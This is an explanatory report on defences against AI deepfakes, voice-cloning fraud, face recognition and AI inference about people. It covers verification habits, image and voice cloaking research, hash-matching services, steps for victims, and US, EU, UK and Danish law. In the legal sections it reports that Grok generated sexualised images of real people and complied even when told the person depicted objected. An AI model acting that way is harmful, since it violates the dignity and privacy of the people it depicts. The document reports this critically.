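Hanging up and ringing the relative on a saved number exposes most voice-cloning scams, however good the clone is, because a cloned voice doesn't give the fraudster control of the relative's phone. It has to be an outgoing call, because fraudsters can fake the number shown on an incoming one. The check takes a few minutes and fails mainly when the relative doesn't answer. The next step is then to ring someone who may be with them. DeStefano found out that her daughter was safe through other people, who reached the girl's father.

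Calling back also works for recorded messages. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not blindly trust voice messages’*, a Hong Kong man lost about $1.27 million to fraudsters who imitated his father in WhatsApp voice notes. The recipient of a voice note has time to phone the supposed sender because it isn't a live call.

The FBI and Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau also recommend a family code word, according to *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026). In Arshad's article *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (2026), a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion gives the same advice, because a familiar voice lowers people's defences.

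A family code word is free, but relatives may forget it, strangers may overhear it, and a trusted friend may give it away. A fake kidnapper can also refuse to let the supposed daughter answer, so her silence doesn't prove whether the call is real. Hearing the right word is good evidence that a caller is genuine. If the caller doesn't give it, that is a reason to hang up and call the relative back. There is little public evidence on how often families remember their word, or think to ask for it, during a frightening call.

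One blogger has proposed replacing a family's code word with six digits that change every 30 seconds. Each relative scans the same QR code into an authenticator app, the kind used to sign in to websites. The app combines a secret key from the QR code with the current time, so every phone in the family shows the same digits. During a call, each person reads out half of them. A fraudster who guesses three digits has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, and any digits overheard soon expire. But everyone needs the app and a phone within reach, and a thief who unlocks one relative's phone can pass as any of them. A code word is probably better for families with a relative who dislikes apps.

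Turning off voice login is a simple precaution. In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that cloned voices have deceived identity checks at banks and government agencies. Their examples include journalists who got into their own accounts in 2023, which shows that these checks can be fooled but not how often criminals do it. Customers can ask their bank to use a passcode or a registered device instead, though this is less convenient, especially for people who have trouble typing.

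### Cloaking photos and recordings

Some researchers have tried to make published photos and recordings useless to AI. Their tools, often called cloaks, change a file so slightly that people barely notice, but a model computes a very different embedding from it. If x is the photo, Φ(x) its embedding and δ the change, the software looks for the δ that gives the

maximum of distance(Φ(x), Φ(x + δ)), with |δ| < ρ

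where ρ is the largest change allowed. It starts with a small change and adjusts it many times, each time in a direction that moves the embedding further away.

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues at the University of Chicago, 2020) presents a tool of the same name that alters, or "cloaks", photos to mislead face recognition. If a woman cloaks her photos before posting them, a company that collects them stores embeddings far from her real one. When a street camera later records her uncloaked face, the system finds no match or matches her to someone else. The researchers reported at least 95% protection, and at least 80% with the help of a decoy account when half of the collected photos were uncloaked.

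*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced PhotoGuard, which alters photos to make them harder to edit with AI. One version makes the editor's encoder represent a photo much as it would a plain grey picture, so the edits look unrealistic. AntiFake, from the same year, alters voice recordings to shift the embedding that a voice-cloning system uses to control whose voice it produces. According to *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025), its developers calculated the changes against several models at once so that they would be more likely to work on others.

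*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) found that the first version of Fawkes, released in July 2020, was ineffective against a face recognition model from March 2021. By then, people had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times.

The main difficulty with cloaking is that once a company has copied a cloaked photo, the owner can't update the cloak, but the company can run every later model on its copy. Faces change slowly, so the copy stays useful for years. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a new model defeats a particular cloak. The chance that the cloak still works after ten years is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A better version of the tool would protect only the photos that people post from then on.

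Cloaks against editing have done badly in recent tests too. Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026), in *BODYBENCH*, tried four of them against nudification, using AI-generated people. Only one setting of one tool worked, and only under conditions that no real user could guarantee. In *Copying As Defense*, Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) tested cloaks on two newer editors, with 30 full-body pictures and 15 editing instructions for each. An AI model judged whether each edit had succeeded:

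| Cloak | Successful edits, FLUX.1 Kontext | Successful edits, FIBO Edit | Minutes to cloak one photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 81.8% | – |
| PhotoGuard | 81.8% | 81.3% | Less than 1 |
| DeContext | 24.9% | 66.4% | 16–18 |
| Diff-PGD | 44.2% | 47.6% | 17–20 |
| Copying-as-Defense | 5.1% | 56.4% | 11–13 |

PhotoGuard made practically no difference. The researchers' own tool, Copying-as-Defense, leads the editor to reproduce the original picture instead of changing it. It worked very well on one editor, but more than half of the edits still succeeded on the other. The researchers computed each cloak for the editor they tested it on, but someone posting a photo can't know which editor a stranger will use. They did not test whether the cloaks survive compression.

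Ordinary handling of a photo can weaken a cloak. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, found that routine processing undermined every kind of tool they examined, including one designed to survive compression by social networks. They warn that even a screenshot may do so. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) reports that light processing removed most of the protection from all but one of the earlier tools it tested. According to *DiE-VL* (2026), existing tools fail when a photo must withstand both different editors and normal sharing. The last two papers each promote a new cloak, so their researchers had a reason to look for faults in the old ones.

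Tang and Bharati (2026) partly disagree. In *PREEMPT*, they found that compression or blurring alone left most of the protection intact. But that test measured how much a cloaked picture still differed from the original, not whether AI editing tools then failed to alter it. The editing tools they used elsewhere in the study were older.

Voice cloaks have similar problems. Fan and colleagues tested three of them against six cloning systems and concluded that they may give users a false sense of security, because processing the audio can remove much of the protection. *SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also says that earlier tools can't effectively prevent cloning, and offers a newer one. No cloak helps with a recording that somebody else makes and posts, such as the birthday video with the grandmother's voice.

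Cloaking does little harm when people would have posted the photo anyway. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry more about cautious people who rely on cloaking and post pictures they would otherwise have kept private.

### Blocking copies of a known image

Hash matching can't prevent a fake, but it can stop copies of one from spreading. StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, uses it for intimate images of adults:

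1. The victim selects the image on their own phone or computer.
2. Software on that device computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. The image never leaves the device.
3. StopNCII sends the hash to participating platforms.
4. The platforms compare it with what users upload, review any match, and block or remove the file.

StopNCII accepts nude deepfakes, according to its *FAQ*. For photos, it uses hashes that change only slightly when the picture changes slightly. One of these, PDQ, is a string of 256 ones and zeros. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about half of these digits, while the hash of a resized copy usually differs from the original's in only a few, so a platform can count up to 31 differences as a match. For videos, StopNCII uses a hash called MD5, which changes completely if even one bit of the file changes.

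StopNCII can miss a picture that has been cropped or filtered, or a video that has been shortened. It also doesn't cover encrypted messages or websites that don't take part. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* notes that victims can't submit an image if they have no copy of it.

Hash matching can also miss newly generated versions. If a classmate runs a girl's yearbook photo through a nudification app twice, the app generates a different body each time, so the hash of the first image may not match the second. Hashing the yearbook photo in advance wouldn't help, because its hash is unlikely to match either fake.

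By late 2025, people were using StopNCII to protect 2 million images, according to SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). StopNCII's partners included Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit and X. The total suggests demand for the service, but it doesn't show how many uploads the platforms blocked. Meta also planned to share hashes of images it had removed itself, so some victims would not have to submit them.

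### After a fake appears

Advice from the FTC and from RAINN's *How To Report & Remove Non-Consensual Intimate Images (NCII) Online*, a guide by an American organisation that supports victims of sexual violence, suggests roughly this order for sexual images:

1. **Preserve evidence.** Save screenshots, links, usernames and messages before they disappear. If the image shows a child, save the links and usernames but don't copy or forward the image, which can be a crime even for a parent.
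2. **Report the image and request its removal.** The option is often behind three dots beside the post. American law gives covered platforms 48 hours to remove it.
3. **Limit further copies.** Adults can use StopNCII. For images of anyone under 18, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a similar service called Take It Down.
4. **Follow up.** If the platform misses the deadline, report it to the FTC, whose form accepts up to five images from the same platform. Report the person responsible to the police and, in the United States, the FBI.
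5. **Get support.** A trusted friend, a helpline or a victims' organisation can help, and there is no need to finish the other steps first.

Victims of nudification should keep the original, clothed photograph as evidence. If someone threatens to publish an image, the FTC advises victims not to pay or send more pictures, to cut off contact and to tell somebody they trust. It makes sense to save the threats before blocking the sender. A person who has sent money after a cloned-voice call should ring the bank first, because it may still be able to stop the payment.

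### Who should carry the burden

All of this advice puts the work on people who did nothing wrong. A girl who takes down her photos because boys at school might put them through an app gives up part of her public life, while the boys and the app's owner give up nothing. The advice can also turn into blame if people later ask a victim why her pictures were public. Artists who stopped posting on X because of its editing button lost an audience over a decision the company made.

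Some researchers who study cloaks share this concern. Salman and colleagues want AI companies to provide the protection and train future models so that old cloaks still work on them. That would address the timing problem for companies that cooperate, but not for models people have already downloaded. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that users' only hope against face recognition is legislation restricting it.

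Some protective measures take little effort and work now. A grandmother who gets a call that sounds like her grandson can hang up and call him back, without waiting for a new law or going offline. Advice to stay offline is much harder to defend, because it asks people to give up more and fails as soon as a friend posts a picture of them. Companies can also protect people who take no precautions, for instance by building chatbots that refuse to sexualise photographs of real people, as some already do.

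## What the law offers the people affected

Victims of sexual deepfakes have the strongest legal protection, because American and European lawmakers have written rules specifically for them. People who appear in other deepfakes mostly depend on older laws about reputation, likeness and personal data. Some of these laws are strict, but they are hard to use against a deepfake's maker if nobody can find them.

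### Removing a sexual image

The American Take It Down Act became law in May 2025. Since May 19, 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' posts have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The duty covers deepfakes and copies of the image, according to FTC advice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a statement that the person did not consent to its publication. Victims don't have to prove that the image is fake, because the rule covers real ones too.

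The Act counts an image as intimate only if it shows nudity or sexual conduct, so most of the bikini pictures that Grok posted in January 2026 would not qualify. A fake must also be indistinguishable from a real picture to a reasonable person, and courts have not yet settled whether a fake with a visible "AI-generated" label can meet that test. The duty to look for copies covers only identical ones, so a new fake made from the same photograph needs a new request.

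The FTC enforces the deadline and can seek penalties of about $53,000 per violation. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites on May 20, the day after the duty began, according to the news site Newsroom America. The agency does not appear to have sued a platform for missing the deadline yet, so it is unclear how it would treat a site that answers most requests on time but misses some.

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that the Take It Down Act makes wrongful removal too easy. Deleting is the safe choice for a platform with 48 hours to decide, because it risks a penalty if it leaves an unlawful picture up but can't be held liable for removing a lawful one in good faith. American copyright law has a similar removal procedure, but it lets uploaders object and get their material restored, and it penalises people who knowingly file false claims. The Act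 has neither safeguard. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, criticised the removal provision for this reason. An appeal procedure for uploaders would answer much of the objection, and the picture could stay offline during the appeal.

British law has no comparable general deadline in force, but the Online Safety Act requires platforms to remove illegal intimate images swiftly once they know about them. In September, the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of such images. Under government plans described by Digital Watch, a victim would report an image once, all platforms would remove it, and hash matching would block new uploads. Internet providers would block websites that refused to comply.

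### Punishing or suing the maker

Under American federal law, publishing a sexual deepfake of an adult without their consent can bring up to two years in prison. The maximum is three years if the victim is a minor. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended or caused harm. Prosecutors have used the law repeatedly, though Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) describes a report that raised serious questions about some of the cases.

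The Act punishes publication and threats to publish, but not making an image and keeping it. Britain went further in February 2026 by making it a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask somebody else to create one. British law also counts pictures of people in their underwear as intimate. EU countries have until June 2027 to make it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm.

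A conviction doesn't necessarily bring the victim any money. Since 2022, Americans have been able to sue in federal court over intimate images shared without consent and claim $150,000, but Congress wrote that law with real images in mind. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would also let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. Even a generous right to sue does little for a victim if the person who made the image is a 15-year-old with no money or uses an anonymous account.

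Tricking someone out of money with a cloned voice is fraud, just as it would be if the criminal imitated the voice without AI. American regulators also ruled in 2024 that automated calls with AI voices need the recipient's prior consent. Neither rule makes it easier to find a caller who used a false number.

### Banning the tools

On December 2, 2026, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament approved the regulation by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its publication *AI Act*.

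Consent must be explicit, informed and specific to the image. A woman who posts a holiday photo has not consented to a nude version of it, even if she once posed nude for someone else. An app designed to make sexual images of real people therefore needs a reliable way to obtain and prove the consent of the person shown. The failure of Sora's face check suggests that this will be hard.

For general image generators, the ban depends on safeguards. A company breaks it by offering a system if

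- sexual images of real people are a foreseeable and reproducible result that doesn't require significant technical changes, and
- the company lacks reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them and to correct misuse that it observes or learns about.

The regulation's introduction mentions filters, training a model to refuse, and detecting abusive users as possible measures. A company with good filters doesn't break the law just because a determined user gets past them. But a company would struggle to defend a chatbot that complied even when told that the person depicted objected, as Grok did in the Reuters tests.

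The ban covers only exposed intimate parts and explicit sexual activity, and the introduction specifically excludes partially nude pictures that reveal neither. This leaves a large gap in the Grok case, because a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini falls outside the ban, however humiliating she finds it. The ban on using such systems applies only to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A boy who nudifies a classmate at home therefore doesn't break this ban, though he may break criminal law.

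The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the higher limit applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A small nudification company with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000. The fine may hurt the company less than an order to leave the market, especially if it expects nobody to collect the money.

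The law applies to companies outside the EU that offer their systems in the EU, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but enforcing it against them is difficult. Nine of the ten leading nudification websites were still available in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, about one in six of them from the EU. The only site that appeared to have closed was governed by Estonian law.

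Green members of the European Parliament commissioned that check, and one of them, Lena Schilling, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The check shows that the sites' operators felt little need to comply in advance, despite more than four months' notice, but it took place on the ban's first day and so can't show that enforcement has failed. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools. This may be more effective than pursuing each website, since app stores and advertising networks have offices in Europe and much more to lose. The Commission is also consulting on guidelines for the ban until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

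Models that anyone can download are harder to control than apps, because closing an app doesn't remove the model behind it, and somebody else can put that model into a new app the next day. The Next Web reported in July on an AI Forensics audit of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and run them in public demonstrations called Spaces. Only 3% of the Spaces audited moderated their output.

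Minnesota has passed its own law against nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), who writes about technology law and condemns both the apps and Grok, expects the company to have a good case because the law is "ridiculously overbroad". American courts can strike down a law that forbids a substantial amount of protected speech. A ban on tools is especially vulnerable to this objection because the same tool can make an unlawful nude of a classmate and a lawful picture of a consenting adult. The EU wrote exceptions for consent, unrealistic pictures and adequate safeguards into its ban, and justified the ban partly as narrowly tailored. Those exceptions make the ban easier to defend, but they also give companies more grounds to argue that it doesn't apply to them.

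### The investigations of X

Ofcom opened a case against X on January 12, 2026, over reports that people were using Grok to make and share sexual images of others, and the case was still open in December. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It dropped its assessment of X's child-protection duties for now, after X fixed a fault that had let some unverified accounts see pornography.

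Ofcom has not issued a provisional decision, and X could respond to one before Ofcom made a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a service. A woman whom Grok undressed in an image in early January has waited almost a year without a ruling on whether X broke the law, and she would not receive the money from any fine.

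The European Commission also opened an investigation of X in January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets rules for online platforms. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* reports that the Commission had fined X €120 million at the end of 2025 for other breaches, including failing to give researchers access to public data. That case took about two years, so a quick decision on Grok would be unusual.

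These cases bear on whether the EU needed a new ban. The law professor Guido Noto La Diega argued in the University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes* that regulators could already order X to change the feature or switch it off, and fine it if it refused. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the ban through the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that there was a perceived gap in the law.

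Both have a point, because they are about different products. Grok posted its images on a large social network, which the DSA covers. A website that only makes nude images and hands them to the user is generally outside the DSA, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*. British law has a similar gap. Ofcom has said it has limited powers over standalone chatbots, Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports. So existing rules were probably enough to stop Grok from posting such images publicly, if regulators had used them faster, but not to stop nudification apps from making them for private users.

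### Control over a face or voice

A right to one's likeness would cover non-sexual fakes too. Many American states have a "right of publicity", but it grew out of disputes over celebrities in advertisements, and some states require a commercial use or a likeness with commercial value. Britain has no general right of this kind. The singer Rihanna won a case there over a T-shirt with her picture because shoppers might have thought she had endorsed it, an argument that someone who isn't famous could hardly make. Since 1907, Germany has required consent to publish most pictures of people, whether or not they are famous.

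On October 8, 2026, Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill specifically on deepfakes. It would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of people's appearance or voice without their consent. The bill would protect all citizens, and a central aim is to make platforms remove such imitations quickly (B.T., *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer*, 2026). Stampe hoped it would take effect at the new year, but it still needed parliamentary approval (The News International, *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent*, 2026).

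Such a rule appeals to people who aren't famous because it treats the lack of consent as a wrong in itself. They don't have to show that the fake damaged their reputation, cost them money or looked sexual. But the bill targets sharing, so it would probably not help a grandmother whose cloned voice a fraudster used on a single phone call.

The bill allows satire, parody and political or social criticism unless they amount to misinformation that poses a serious danger to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe expects that line to be difficult to draw and wants the courts to draw it. Someone turned a photo from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak, and she found it a violation even though it might have carried a satire label. Ministers have to put up with more mockery than private people do,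 but a platform that receives thousands of complaints may remove jokes about a minister as well as fakes of a schoolgirl.

In the United States, members of Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES bill in April 2025. It would give everyone, famous or not, a federal right over realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance, with exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody. A person could demand removal and sue for damages of at least $5,000 per work. They could also ask a court clerk for a subpoena requiring a platform to identify the uploader. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes the bill, partly because it would push platforms towards automatic filters that can't recognise parody, and because people could use the subpoenas to unmask critics. The subpoenas would help private victims more than the bill's other powers, but they are also the most open to abuse. Requiring a judge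 to look at the fake before ordering disclosure would reduce that danger but slow the procedure.

British ministers have also considered a likeness right. A government consultation on copyright and AI, launched in December 2024, asked whether existing protection against digital replicas was good enough.

### The duty to mark AI content

The AI Act also requires disclosure that content is artificial. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect, and deployers who make deepfakes must label them for viewers. Both duties began on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies whose systems were already on the market had until December 2 to add the machine-readable marks. That delay did not apply to the labels for viewers, as the Slovenian regulator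 AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

Under draft guidelines summarized in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, chatbots, AI-generated text* (2026), a deployer must label a realistic likeness even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone. Obvious art and satire need only a discreet notice that doesn't spoil the work. The maximum fine for breaking either duty is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, again with the lower limit for small companies.

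These duties will help most with fakes people make with mainstream products. A private person who makes a deepfake for personal reasons isn't a deployer, so the labelling duty doesn't apply to them. The company behind the tool must still mark its output, but only as far as is technically feasible, and someone who runs a model on their own computer can often switch the watermark off.

### Stopping face databases

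European data protection law is much stricter about identifying people than about faking them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that computes embeddings to identify people is processing biometric data. It needs their explicit consent or one of a few narrow exceptions. Clearview AI had neither when it copied billions of photographs from the web, and several regulators fined it:

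| Country | Year | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | The regulator ordered deletion of data on people in Italy |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | The regulator ordered deletion of data on people in Greece |
| France | 2022 | €20 million | A further €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million | A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, and a higher tribunal revived the case in 2025 |
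| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | The regulator considered holding the company's directors personally responsible |

The fines within the EU add up to €95.7 million. Clearview has no office there and denies that the GDPR applies to it. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb said the company had ignored the European authorities, and filed a criminal complaint against it and its managers. A criminal case could at least make travel to Europe risky for the managers.

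Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. This removes any doubt about whether a company could justify such a database under the GDPR. The ban does not cover voice databases.

People in the American state of Illinois have had more success getting compensation. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting someone's face scan or voiceprint. People can sue without waiting for a regulator, and the state's supreme court decided in 2019 that they don't have to show any injury beyond the violation itself. The law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over its photo-tagging feature, and about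 1.6 million people received a few hundred dollars each.

Clearview settled an Illinois case in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling its face database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. In a later class action it had too little cash to pay, so in 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gives the people affected 23% of the company, a stake then worth about $52 million. This remedy is odd because people who objected to Clearview's business will benefit if it grows. Still, a state law that lets individuals sue has changed what Clearview sells, while the larger European fines seem to have had little effect on it.

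### Controlling what others infer

The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data, including data on health, political opinions and sexual orientation. Few people hand over such facts directly, so the usefulness of this protection depends largely on whether it also covers inferred facts.

In August 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that publishing data which can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required certain people to publish online declarations of interests that included the name of their spouse or partner. Readers can often tell from that name whether the couple are of the same sex, even though a name isn't sensitive in itself.

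In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court added that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A company that labels a straight man as gay can't avoid the rule by pointing out that its software was wrong. This suits attribute inference because many of its positive results are false.

A broad reading would make almost all photographs sensitive, since nearly all of them can reveal something about ethnicity or health. A school would then need special grounds to print a class picture. The GDPR partly avoids this by treating photographs as biometric data only when somebody processes them with technology that can identify a person. It is less certain how far C-184/20 extends to pictures from which nobody has tried to infer anything.

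Winning compensation for an inference about a person is difficult. Austria's postal service used statistics on addresses and demographics to estimate which parties people might support. One man was offended at being linked to a party he rejected and asked for €1,000. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR alone doesn't entitle anyone to money. The person must have suffered actual damage, although it need not be serious.

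The AI Act bans some inferences outright. Since February 2025, companies may not use AI to infer emotions from the faces or voices of workers or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. The classroom cameras in Hangzhou would therefore be illegal in the EU, and so would software that monitors the mood of call-centre staff. Companies can still use the same software on customers, as long as they tell the customers and comply with the GDPR.

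Another ban covers systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. A commercial version of Wang and Kosinski's classifier would fall under it. Health and personality are not on the list, so a company may still offer to judge from a job applicant's face how conscientious they are. The Act classes hiring software as "high-risk" and requires testing, documentation and human oversight, but those duties do not begin until December 2, 2027, according to Parliament's summary of the 2026 amendments.

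Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford proposed a broader solution in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that the GDPR gives people more control over the data they supply than over the conclusions companies draw from it. Under their proposal, a company that wanted to make a high-risk inference, one that is invasive or damaging and hard to verify, would first have to justify three things:

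1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
3. whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable. Retorio's interview software, whose personality scores changed when an actress put on glasses, would fail the third test. Voice analysis that screens for depression might pass all three tests in a clinic that follows up each result with an examination, but fail the second when an employer uses it. The proposal doesn't specify how reliable an inference must be, so a regulator would have to decide that for each use. It is also aimed at organisations, so it wouldn't stop a jealous acquaintance from asking a chatbot about someone's voice.

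### A non-sexual fake from an unknown maker abroad

Suppose a video appears to show a nursery teacher screaming at a toddler. Someone in another country made it on their own computer, using her photo from the nursery's website, and posted it from an anonymous account. Parents are sharing it.

A woman shown in a non-sexual deepfake video can't rely on the 48-hour deadline, because it applies only to sexual images. The video has no watermark because the maker used a downloaded model and switched the watermark off. The maker has probably defamed her, but she doesn't know whom to sue. In the United States she can file a case against an unknown defendant and ask the court to order the platform to hand over account records, but those may lead only to a service that hides the user's location. If she identifies the maker and wins, she still needs a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

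A victim's remaining option is to complain to the platform that hosts the deepfake. American law protects platforms from most claims over what users post, so she depends mainly on the platform's own rules. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires the platform to handle her complaint and explain its decision. She can appeal, and then take the dispute to an independent body without going to court. She can also invoke the GDPR, because a video of an identifiable person is personal data even if it is false.

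The Court of Justice strengthened that last option in December 2025. In *Russmedia*, an unidentified person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian website that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The Court held that the website's operator shared responsibility under the GDPR and should have checked the advertisement for sensitive data before publishing it. The teacher's video probably contains no sensitive data of that kind, and it is unclear how far the ruling applies to social networks. Still, the ruling makes it harder for a website to claim that only the unknown user is responsible.

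A platform can remove a nonconsensual nude image without deciding whether it is real, but to judge the teacher's complaint, it has to know whether she screamed at the child. If she did, parents have good reason to see the video. A nursery worker who really mistreats children could make the same complaint. Denmark's bill wouldn't solve this problem, because it covers imitations, and somebody would still have to decide whether the video is one. Her best evidence may be colleagues who were there, or a room in the video that doesn't exist at her nursery. If that convinces the platform, she may get the video taken down within days, but the person who made it will probably never be taken to court.
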